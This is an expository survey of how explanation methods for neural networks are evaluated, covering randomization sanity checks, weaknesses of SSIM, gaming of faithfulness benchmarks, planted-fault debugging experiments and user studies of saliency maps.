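Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began by noting that two tests rank explanation methods differently. In one test, they ranked the regions of a photo by attribution, replaced the 30 highest-ranked with blurred copies, and recorded how far the prediction fell. They averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet photos for each of three networks. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than all three on the randomization test. Several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also beat those three. LRP passes the output score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it.

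Doing well on a test that blurs image regions doesn't prove that an explanation method is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues found that an edge detector was among the best methods on one such test. Binder and colleagues concede that these tests also use unnatural images, but their explanation of the conflict doesn't depend on which test is better.

Randomizing a network from the top leaves its lower layers intact. If those layers discard colour, the upper layers can't use it whatever their weights are, so a correct attribution gives colour no credit before or after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a trained network, randomized the rest and compared the LRP maps from before and after. In both maps, the lake behind an angler was irrelevant and the outline of the fish was relevant.

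Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to dominate a random layer above them. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into one random unit, and every unit in the first group is 10 times as active as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group has about a 3% chance of matching it, according to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive. Their proof covers only a single unit, but it fits the maps they computed for whole networks.

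Many modern networks also contain skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. In the model $s = 10a + 0.5b$, suppose the term $10a$ travels through the skip connection and 0.5 is the only weight in the randomized layer. If a tester replaces 0.5 with −0.3, the gradient goes from (10, 0.5) to (10, −0.3). It hardly changes because the model hardly changed. Binder and colleagues found this in ResNet-34, which has skip connections. After they randomized one layer, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated strongly with the original scores.

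A network can lose all ability to classify images while many of its layers still work. When Hedström and colleagues randomized networks layer by layer, starting from the last, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, after just one layer. The last layer assigns the class names, so randomizing it ruins the predictions, but the layers below still detect features such as eyes and outlines. An engineer who wants to know why the network chose one class over another needs an explanation map that changes when the last layer does. If she wants to know what the lower layers respond to, a map that stays the same may be correct.

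### How noise improves a score

SSIM rewards noisy maps. When two patches have the same average brightness, and leaving out small constants, it equals

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances. Suppose that a method's underlying map doesn't change at all when the tester randomizes the network. Its variance is 1, so the SSIM is 1, the worst possible score. If the method adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each map, the covariance stays at 1 and each variance rises to 2, so the SSIM falls to 0.5. Noise with a variance of 3 lowers it to 0.25. The method looks four times as sensitive to the network's weights, and it has only become noisier.

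Binder and colleagues prove that if the patches' average brightness is fixed and their covariance isn't negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for pure noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, which helps explain why the plain gradient scores so well. Rank correlation has a similar weakness.

Several of Binder's co-authors helped invent LRP, which does badly on the randomization test, so they had a reason to look for faults in the test. But readers can check the effect of noise on SSIM themselves. Binder and colleagues still recommend the test, but only for deciding whether randomization affects the explanation, not for comparing two methods that both pass.

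### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues, who include two of Binder's co-authors, tried to fix the score with a smooth version, which makes 50 noisy copies of each image, averages their maps and then measures similarity as before. Averaging removes much of the noise that makes gradients look sensitive. The SSIM of gradient-based methods rose sharply, while Guided Backpropagation's barely changed.

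The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one ImageNet network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for another. Averaging also means that the tester scores a cleaner map than the one users normally see, so the smooth test doesn't evaluate the single noisy gradient map a doctor might be looking at.

The efficient version doesn't compare maps at all. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and calculates their entropy $\xi$, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread out. If $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map after the tester has randomized every layer, the result is

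$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

For example, if the original scores are split equally between two bins, the entropy is 0.69. If the new scores are split equally among four bins, it is 1.39, and the result is 1. Hedström and colleagues expect explanations of a random network to be less orderly, so they treat a large rise in entropy as good.

This avoids the problem with SSIM, but the bins record only how many pixels have each score, not where the pixels are. If randomization moved the highlight from the bird to the sky without changing the scores, the result would be 0, the same as for an unchanged map. That change in location would matter to an engineer who needs to know which part of the image the network uses.

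The rankings of ten attribution methods and a set of random scores changed considerably between the original and efficient tests. In the efficient test, Guided Backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the best-known result of the 2018 study. No method was best in all four combinations of network and dataset. The efficient test improved on the original by ranking random scores lower, but in some settings they still ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

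Randomizing from the bottom instead of the top made every method look more sensitive and reduced the differences between them, but changed their order only slightly. Guided Backpropagation might therefore fail an SSIM cut-off in one direction and pass the same cut-off in the other.

Hedström and colleagues also measured each test's reliability on a scale where 1 is ideal. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances to the image or network and different results after large ones. Averaged over their 16 comparisons, the original test scored 0.61, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65. The repairs help a little, but these scores are a weak basis for choosing the best of ten methods, and Hedström and colleagues recommend using several kinds of evaluation together.

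### When the score becomes the goal

Publishing a ranking also gives developers a reason to raise their scores by any available means. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easily they could do so with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.)

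The trick works because texts with most of their words missing don't look like ordinary texts. It uses a detector trained to recognize three kinds of input: a complete text, the highlighted words alone, and the text without the highlighted words. Complete texts go to the original classifier. For the highlighted words alone, the output is full confidence in the predicted label, and for the text without them, it is zero confidence in that label.

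One of their examples is a short film review that the classifier rates positive with a confidence of 0.7. Removing the highlighted words lowers the confidence to 0.4, so the comprehensiveness is 0.3. After they add the detector, removing the same words lowers the confidence to 0, so the comprehensiveness is 0.7, although the prediction and the highlighted words haven't changed.

| Explanation of film reviews | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
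| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector in place, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real method had scored without it, while the classifier's accuracy on complete reviews was unchanged. Hsia and colleagues also found two simple ways to get optimal scores on EVAL-X, which measures how well a separately trained model can predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Both produce explanations that merely encode the label, which EVAL-X was designed to catch.

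The comprehensiveness score is accurate for the combined system, which loses all confidence when the highlighted words are missing, but a reader learns nothing new from it about how the system handles complete reviews. The trick also requires someone to change the model, which an engineer debugging her own classifier has no reason to do, unlike a company that needs a score of 0.6 to sell its product.

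The randomization test is even easier to game, because a developer can add noise to the maps without changing the model. If the noise is seeded by the network's weights, it changes when the weights are randomized, so even an edge detector would pass. This weakens the test both as a veto and as a ranking. If developers submit their methods unaltered, the test can still be used to rule out methods that ignore the model, but a ranking would still be misleading because it rewards the noise that gradients already contain.

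### Highlights when there is nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (December 2025), Kamp, Bakker and Blok trained text classifiers on data in which nothing predicted the label, as in the label randomization test. Each text was a random sequence of 20 words or punctuation marks with a random label. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each and recorded which word or punctuation mark each of six attribution methods ranked highest.

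Since no position was informative, the top-ranked item should have been equally likely to appear anywhere in the text. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from this even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. On texts made of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07. For ModernBERT, the gradient usually picked an item near the start. When each text contained 20 different punctuation marks, the plain gradient with ModernBERT scored only 0.05 for favouring particular positions but 0.56 for favouring particular marks.

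Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal these preferences. In the punctuation results, every method scored within 0.07 of zero on both metrics. The classifiers had learned nothing useful, so removing one item or keeping only that item barely changed their predictions.

Some of the preferences may come from the models. A network that has learned nothing useful can still be slightly more sensitive to its first input, and the gradient would correctly reflect this. Kamp and colleagues attribute part of the preference to the methods because different methods gave different results for the same networks. But methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as they did for the model $2a + ab$, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

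The researchers also trained the models to recognize statements about cause and effect, which both did almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, and they used all six orders so that no position had an advantage. Attributions for BERT still leaned slightly towards the last sentence.

An engineer can use a sanity check without ranking explanation methods. If a method often highlights the first word of her texts, she can retrain the classifier on shuffled labels and see whether the method still highlights it. If it does, she shouldn't treat the highlight as evidence that the first word matters.

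### How much change is enough

Using a sanity check as a veto also requires a cut-off. Adebayo and colleagues didn't set one, and no single cut-off would reproduce their results. Measured by SSIM, GradCAM's maps from Inception v3 changed as slowly as Guided Backpropagation's, so any cut-off that failed one would probably fail both, but GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients passes if the tester keeps the signs of the attributions but does much worse if the tester ignores them.

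Hedström and colleagues count any change as a pass, and all ten of their attribution methods pass, including Guided Backpropagation. That rule is too lenient for debugging, since a map could pass by changing in a few corner pixels. Requiring the similarity to fall to zero is too strict, because a correct map may keep much of its structure.

The engineer's plan for the hospital classifier suggests a better rule: a change in the map is large enough if it reverses her decision to flag the model. Her tool flags a model if more than 5% of the attribution falls on the hospital tag. Suppose the share is 8% for a classifier that relies on the tag and 2% for one that doesn't. Because the tag is small, the two maps might have an SSIM of 0.9, but the change is large enough because only the first model is flagged. If the share fell only from 8% to 7%, the model would still be flagged, so the change would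 be too small, even if noise elsewhere in the map lowered the SSIM to 0.2.

To apply this rule, she needs a second classifier that she knows doesn't rely on the tag, such as one trained on X-rays without tags and checked by pasting tags onto new images. She can't use a network with random weights, because it may respond to any bright patch in the corner of an image, in which case a map that still highlights the tag would be correct.

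## Whether flawed methods find planted faults

The error rates in the engineer's plan have to come from experiments with planted faults, because the experimenters know which models have the fault.

Some faults are a poor test of an attribution method. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that when a fault makes a model's predictions wrong, accuracy figures are enough to reveal it. Engineers need explanations for models that are right for the wrong reasons, such as a classifier that recognises birds by the sky behind them. Experimenters also have to check that the model has learned the planted fault, since a network may ignore it if an easier rule is available.

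### Four faults in image classifiers

In their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues planted four faults: reliance on the background, wrong training labels, accidentally randomized weights, and inputs unlike the training data. Reliance on the background is the clearest case of a model being right for the wrong reasons.

To check that the network trained on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo had learned this fault, they showed it both kinds of background without animals. It gave the label that matched the background 97% of the time.

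They compared maps from 15 attribution methods with two masks. The strict mask gave all the weight to the background and none to the animal. The relaxed mask adjusted this using each method's own map of the same background without an animal. SSIM ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 on the relaxed mask, but from 0.06 to 0.70 on the strict one. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, scored highest on the relaxed mask (0.98) and second lowest on the strict one (0.075).

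The relaxed mask is a lenient test because it partly compares each method with itself. An edge detector would probably score well too, since it would trace the bamboo stalks whether or not a dog stood in front of them. The strict mask is too harsh, because a map that correctly picked out the few stalks the network used would lose points for ignoring the rest. Scoring the methods on a sound network with the same pictures would have made the evidence much stronger.

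For the second fault, the team flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the right label for that image and one trained with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

That similarity is less surprising than it sounds, because the network had one output, the probability $p$ of one of the two animals. The probability of the other is $1 - p$, so the two gradients are exact opposites and a map of their absolute values is the same for both labels. A network trained to label a particular dog as a bird may also rely on the same pixels as one that labels it as a dog.

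The network may not have learned all the wrong labels either. Its training accuracy was 93.2%. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network could have got the other 90% of the images right and learned as few as a third of the flipped labels. The map should not change for an image that the network still labelled correctly.

Training-point ranking, which estimates how much each training image influences a model, may be better suited to finding wrong labels. In a small trial with 50 examples, Adebayo and colleagues had to check 11% of the training set on average to find them this way.

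The test with randomized weights gave much the same results as the model randomization test of 2018. For the last fault, the team ran pictures of clothing through networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet photos, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. For the plain gradient, SSIM was between 0.57 and 0.70, but the rank correlations were all within 0.003 of zero. Two maps can therefore look fairly similar by SSIM even when they don't agree at all on which pixels matter most.

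### When the engineer knows about the tag

In a second study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used SSIM for all their comparisons of saliency maps. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or name a dog's breed. They planted one of three spurious signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class. The tag, for example, appeared only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

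They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. A sound model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. This check is much like the engineer's follow-up test of pasting the tag onto healthy patients' X-rays and doesn't depend on a saliency map.

They then used three main measures of similarity between maps. The first compares a faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high score is good. The second, the false alarm measure, compares a sound model's map of a tagged image with a faulty model's map of the same image, and a variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal one. High scores on both versions are bad, since the sound model doesn't rely on the tag. The third, the cause-for-concern measure, compares the two models' maps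 of an untagged image. If those maps are alike, an engineer can't tell from them that the model is faulty.

These are the average SSIM scores for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty model and ideal map, tagged | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model and ideal map, tagged | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
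| Sound and faulty model, tagged | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sound and faulty model, untagged | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting a tag that the model relied on, even though it is the method best known for failing the randomization test. It also did worst on false alarms.

An engineer who sees a highlighted tag wants to know whether a sound model's map would have highlighted it too, so the difference between the first two rows matters more than either row alone. This difference is 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, 0.13 for SmoothGrad and 0.09 for the gradient. Guided Backpropagation had the largest difference of the four on knee X-rays (0.13) and dog photos (0.07). So although Guided Backpropagation has the most false alarms, it may still be one of the better methods for telling faulty models from sound ones.

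The differences are small, however, and one is in the wrong direction. On dog photos, the gradient maps of sound models resembled the ideal map more closely than those of faulty models did (0.76 against 0.71), so an engineer who relied on that similarity would do worse than by guessing.

SSIM may exaggerate the false alarms. The ideal map is empty except for the tag, so any mostly dark map will match it over most of the image. Some of the alarms may also be partly true. A model counts as sound if adding a tag rarely changes its predicted label, but the tag could still raise the score for a class from 0.05 to 0.2, and an attribution method should show that. Measuring the share of attribution that falls on the tag, as in the engineer's plan, would avoid rewarding maps for matching empty space. It would also let her count how many faulty and sound models exceed her 5% limit, which would give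 her both error rates. An average SSIM gives her neither.

The results for the blurred background were much worse. Across all methods and tasks, the faulty models' maps had an SSIM of only 0.13 to 0.35 with the ideal map, even though the experimenters knew exactly what to look for. A perfect map would show only that the model relies on the background, and the engineer would still have to work out that the blur was responsible.

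### When nobody has mentioned the tag

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that the maps give her no warning in this case.

For three of the four methods, the numbers don't obviously support the conclusion. The similarity (SSIM) between maps from sound and faulty models was only 0.35 to 0.39, and by the study's rule of thumb, a score between 0.2 and 0.4 indicates weak visual similarity. The maps might therefore look different because the fault does show up in them.

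But two sound models may also produce different maps, because their training started from different random weights. If the gradient maps of two sound models have an average SSIM of 0.37, the faulty model's maps differ from a sound model's no more than another sound model's would, and the study's conclusion is right. If the average is 0.80, the fault has changed the maps a lot, and the conclusion is wrong. The 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation is equally hard to interpret without knowing how similar two sound models' maps are. The team could have measured this on ten pairs of sound models, since it had trained five models of each kind from different random seeds.

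Other studies have compared models without planted faults, and the results depend heavily on the attribution method. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared two separately trained copies of the same network. The average structural similarity (SSIM) between the copies' maps was 0.176 for SmoothGrad and 0.643 for XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.85 between LIME maps from networks that differed only in their random seed.

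The SmoothGrad figure of 0.176 is lower than the 0.39 between sound and faulty models in the table, which somewhat supports the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues. The comparison is not conclusive, because the images and networks were different, and SSIM also depends on how the researchers process the maps. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), for example, slight blurring made the maps from two networks trained on separate sets of ImageNet photos more alike. The baseline has to come from the same images, networks and processing as the main comparison.

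Even if the baseline were favourable, the engineer would usually have no sound copy of her model to compare it with. If she did have one, she could tell from a difference between the two models' maps that something had changed, but not that a hospital tag was the cause.

For some methods, there is also a mathematical reason why an untagged image can't reveal the fault. Suppose a model's score is

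$$s = h + 5t$$

where $h$ comes from the bones of the hand and $t$ is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it isn't. On an untagged X-ray, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $t$ an attribution of 0, because $t$ hasn't moved from its baseline. This is correct, since the tag contributed nothing to this score. The gradient with respect to $t$ is 5 whether or not the tag is there, so a gradient map could in principle highlight the empty corner. In a real network, the gradient may be close to zero until part of a tag appears.

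The study's practical advice is therefore to confirm that a model relies on a visible signal by computing attributions for images that contain the signal, and for the class that goes with it. But an engineer must already suspect the signal to choose those images and that class.

### What people concluded from the maps

Both studies also tested whether people could use the maps to judge a model. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some machine learning experience. Participants saw dog photos with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

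| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Judging by their median ratings, participants clearly rejected the models with wrong labels, randomized weights or unfamiliar inputs, but most said they did so because of the predictions, not the attribution maps. The researchers conclude that participants failed to use attributions to identify defective models.

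That conclusion is a little harsh. Looking at the predictions was a sensible way to detect faults that made the predictions wrong. When the model relied on the background, most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, and the median fell by two points for two of the three methods. They were less certain than with the other faults, and some still recommended the model. The researchers acknowledge that dog breeds may have made the predictions unusually easy to check. A person who can't read X-rays would have more reason to look at the map.

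Everyone in that study saw maps, so it can't show how people would have rated the models without them. The 2022 study added a control group that saw only predictions. The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Adebayo and colleagues told only some of the participants about possible spurious signals.

The study also tested two other kinds of explanation, training-point ranking and concept activation. To use concept activation, someone first collects examples of a concept, such as images with hospital tags. The method then measures how strongly the score for a class responds to that concept.

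| Participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are again medians, and 5 means the participant would definitely recommend the model. A 3 is the midpoint, so no method led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model conclusively. Among informed participants, only the concept activation group rejected it.

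But the explanations had some effect. Uninformed participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they saw any kind of explanation, results the researchers mark as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, only the faulty model's median fell. Training-point ranking also lowered the sound model's median to 3, so it may just have made people more sceptical.

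A single point is weak evidence, because in the control group that had been told about the signals, the faulty model got a higher median than the sound one, which is hard to explain except by chance. Still, a slight suspicion could be enough for the engineer to test the model by pasting a tag onto some X-rays. Neither study asked participants what they would test.

### A classifier that reads the maps

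If people don't notice a planted fault when they look at a saliency map, the map may contain no sign of it, or the sign may be too subtle for them to see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to find out which is true by giving the maps to a second classifier.

They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated shapes. The planted signal was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. They computed Integrated Gradients maps from 70 models of each kind and trained the second classifier to tell which kind of model each map came from. Then they tested it on new images and the remaining 30 models of each kind, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

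On dSprites, a collection of flat shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of maps when the signal was a square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise. On 3dshapes, which shows solid objects in a coloured room, it was right at least 98.7% of the time for every signal. It was this accurate even for images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing suspicious in those maps.

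So the maps contained information about the fault, which counts against the claim that they give no warning. But an engineer may not be able to use this information, because the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same fault it was meant to detect. An engineer who could build 70 models that rely on a stripe would already know about the stripe, and could test her own model by adding a stripe to its images. A more useful experiment would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and noise, and test it on models that rely on stripes.

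The information also might not be about where the fault is. The scores in an Integrated Gradients map add up to the change in output from the baseline. If faulty models were generally more confident than sound ones, the classifier could tell them apart by adding up the scores, unless someone had rescaled the maps. An engineer could check for this by training another classifier on the models' outputs alone. If it did equally well, the maps would have added nothing to the information in the outputs.

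Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the older measures. They scored artificial heat maps of pure noise on the three measures from the study of tags and stripes. The noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996, and ideal maps scored between 0.990 and 1.000, so it would be hard to tell a perfect method from a useless one by these scores alone. The second classifier showed a much clearer difference, with 82% accuracy on the ideal maps and 51% on the noise.

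This result conflicts with a check in the earlier study. Adebayo and colleagues found that two images of random noise had an SSIM below 0.00023. The difference may come from the scale of the maps. The earlier formula for SSIM left out a small constant, $c$. With it, the formula for two equally bright patches is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + c}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c}$$

The constant is commonly 0.0009 for scores between 0 and 1. For two patches of unrelated noise, the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero. If each patch has a variance of 0.00001, the SSIM is about 0.98, because the constant is much larger than the variances. Rescaling the same noise so that each variance is 0.08 lowers the SSIM to about 0.006. The high scores for noise may therefore reflect how the maps were scaled, not a flaw in the three measures. In either case, the raw scores mean little without a baseline from the same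 experiment.

### Shortcuts made of words

The results for text are more encouraging, at least when researchers choose the right method. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added nonsense words to film reviews and to online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest case, one of these words determined the label. In the second, it did so only if another was present, and in the third, the order of two words determined the label. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a shorter account with the same title, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". The training data label this as negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea", but the same review with only "zeroa" keeps its original positive label.

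The team checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts where only the shortcut could predict the label, models trained on data containing it were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so an engineer who checked only that figure would have missed the fault.

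They then measured the share of shortcut words that each method ranked first for one-word shortcuts, or in the top two for the others. The table shows the lowest and highest results across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
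| Gradient, average | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The Integrated Gradients results here use a marker for a hidden or unknown word as the baseline. With a different baseline, the method's lowest result for BERT was 0.10.

The first two rows use the same gradient but score it differently. These models represent each word as a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3) for a shortcut word and (1, 1) for an ordinary word. Averaging gives 0 and 1, so the ordinary word ranks first. Taking the length, the square root of the summed squares, gives 4.2 and 1.4, so the shortcut word ranks first. Bastings and colleagues think this choice explains why another team, which used averages,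 found one-word shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

A method that works on one network can fail on another. The length of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only one word of a two-word shortcut. Gradient times input found every one-word shortcut in the LSTM but as few as 29% of them in BERT. An engineer debugging a BERT classifier could use the length of the gradient even though it does worse on LSTMs.

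The team scored the methods on models that relied on the shortcut, so these hit rates don't show how often a method would put "zeroa" first for a model that ignores it. This matters especially for the gradient, because Kamp and colleagues found that with ModernBERT the gradient often favoured certain punctuation marks when nothing in the text predicted the label. Bastings and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, on a single trained copy of each model.

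The planted shortcuts were extreme too, since they completely determined the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier tests in general, and uses a new dataset with weaker shortcuts whose effect on the model is known. Most of the evidence on planted faults comes from networks that are small and old by current standards, such as BERT and ResNet-50. An engineer who works with a vision transformer or a large language model shouldn't rely on error rates from these networks, but she can plant a fault in a copy of her own model and measure the rates herself.

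### Finding an example that shows the fault

A nonsense word at the top of a ranking is easy to notice, but real faults often involve ordinary words. Idahl and colleagues planted a fault of this kind by deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie" from the training data. A model trained on the remaining reviews learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive review. On test reviews that contained the word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

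Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word "movie". An engineer who looked at 30 reviews chosen at random would have at least a 36% chance of seeing none that did. She would need to look at about 90 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Nothing would look wrong in the maps for the other reviews, however faithful the method was.

Many user studies avoid this difficulty by showing participants only examples that contain the fault. Idahl and colleagues object that this uses knowledge an engineer wouldn't have, and so may make explanations look more useful than they are in practice. They see promise in having a program group similar attribution maps. The reviews with "movie" highlighted might then form their own group, and the engineer could look at a few examples from each group instead of 90 random reviews.

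## Whether faithfulness scores predict usefulness in practice

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found in experiments that an attribution method's faithfulness score is only weakly related to how much the method helps people, and the relation may even be negative. An engineer who skips the work of planting faults and picks the method with the best score may therefore not get the most helpful one.

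### Learning to predict a classifier

Three experiments drew on 1,150 people recruited online, with about 240 left in each after screening. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with a classifier's predictions and then guessed its predictions for seven new images. Some also saw an attribution map with each training image, but nobody saw maps during the tests. A guess was correct if it matched the classifier, even when the classifier was wrong.

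The measure of usefulness, called utility, is the accuracy of people who trained with maps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them. A utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference. Each experiment had its own task:

- Huskies and wolves: the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its predictions were wrong, so people who went by the animal would match it only half the time.
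- Leaves: the classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape, so people had to notice details such as veins.
- Foxes: the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes in ImageNet photos, and half of its predictions were wrong.

| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
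| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round on huskies and wolves, people who had trained with GradCAM maps correctly predicted the classifier's output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had trained without maps. No method improved predictions on the fox images. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in output. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over training without maps.

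The maps helped more with leaves than the table suggests. People without maps already averaged 75% accuracy on leaves, so even a perfect score would give a utility of only 1.33. SmoothGrad maps cut the error rate from 25% to 15%.

Colin and colleagues then compared utility with deletion, a faithfulness metric. Like AOPC, deletion rates a method better the faster the classifier's score drops as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful. They conclude that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful.

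Six methods and three tasks are too few to support that conclusion. With six points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The fox task adds little evidence because the explanations didn't help there. Deletion may also be a poor measure of faithfulness, since Tomsett and colleagues found that the results of such tests depend on the colour that replaces the deleted pixels. So the experiments give engineers a reason not to choose a method by its deletion score, but they don't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

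Deletion tests which pixels support the prediction for one image, but the participants had to work out a rule for new images. A map could accurately highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour.

Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on foxes because a saliency map shows where to look but not what the classifier sees there. Snow and grass look so different that pointing at them is enough, whereas the ears of two foxes look much the same. In support, the researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The correlation was strong, but it rests on three tasks that differ in many other ways. The researchers also tested whether simpler maps, meaning those whose image files compress better, were more useful. They were for huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves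 were inconclusive.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) summarises this work as showing that attribution methods can identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. The leaf task doesn't fit this summary well, because the team chose it as a hard problem for non-experts and three methods helped.

### Judging one prediction at a time

A doctor may only want to know whether to accept the classifier's answer for one patient, rather than learn its general rule. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied this kind of decision in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 people an image with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people also saw a heat map from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label by themselves. Others saw the three training images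 of the predicted class most similar to the input, or a heat map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier.

| People also saw | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

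On ImageNet, the similar images were significantly better than GradCAM. A map that highlights the bird does little to help people decide whether it is a lorikeet or a bee-eater, but three photos of lorikeets make the difference obvious. With dog breeds, the similar images and Extremal Perturbation both made people significantly worse at the task, perhaps because two breeds can look almost identical to someone who doesn't know dogs.

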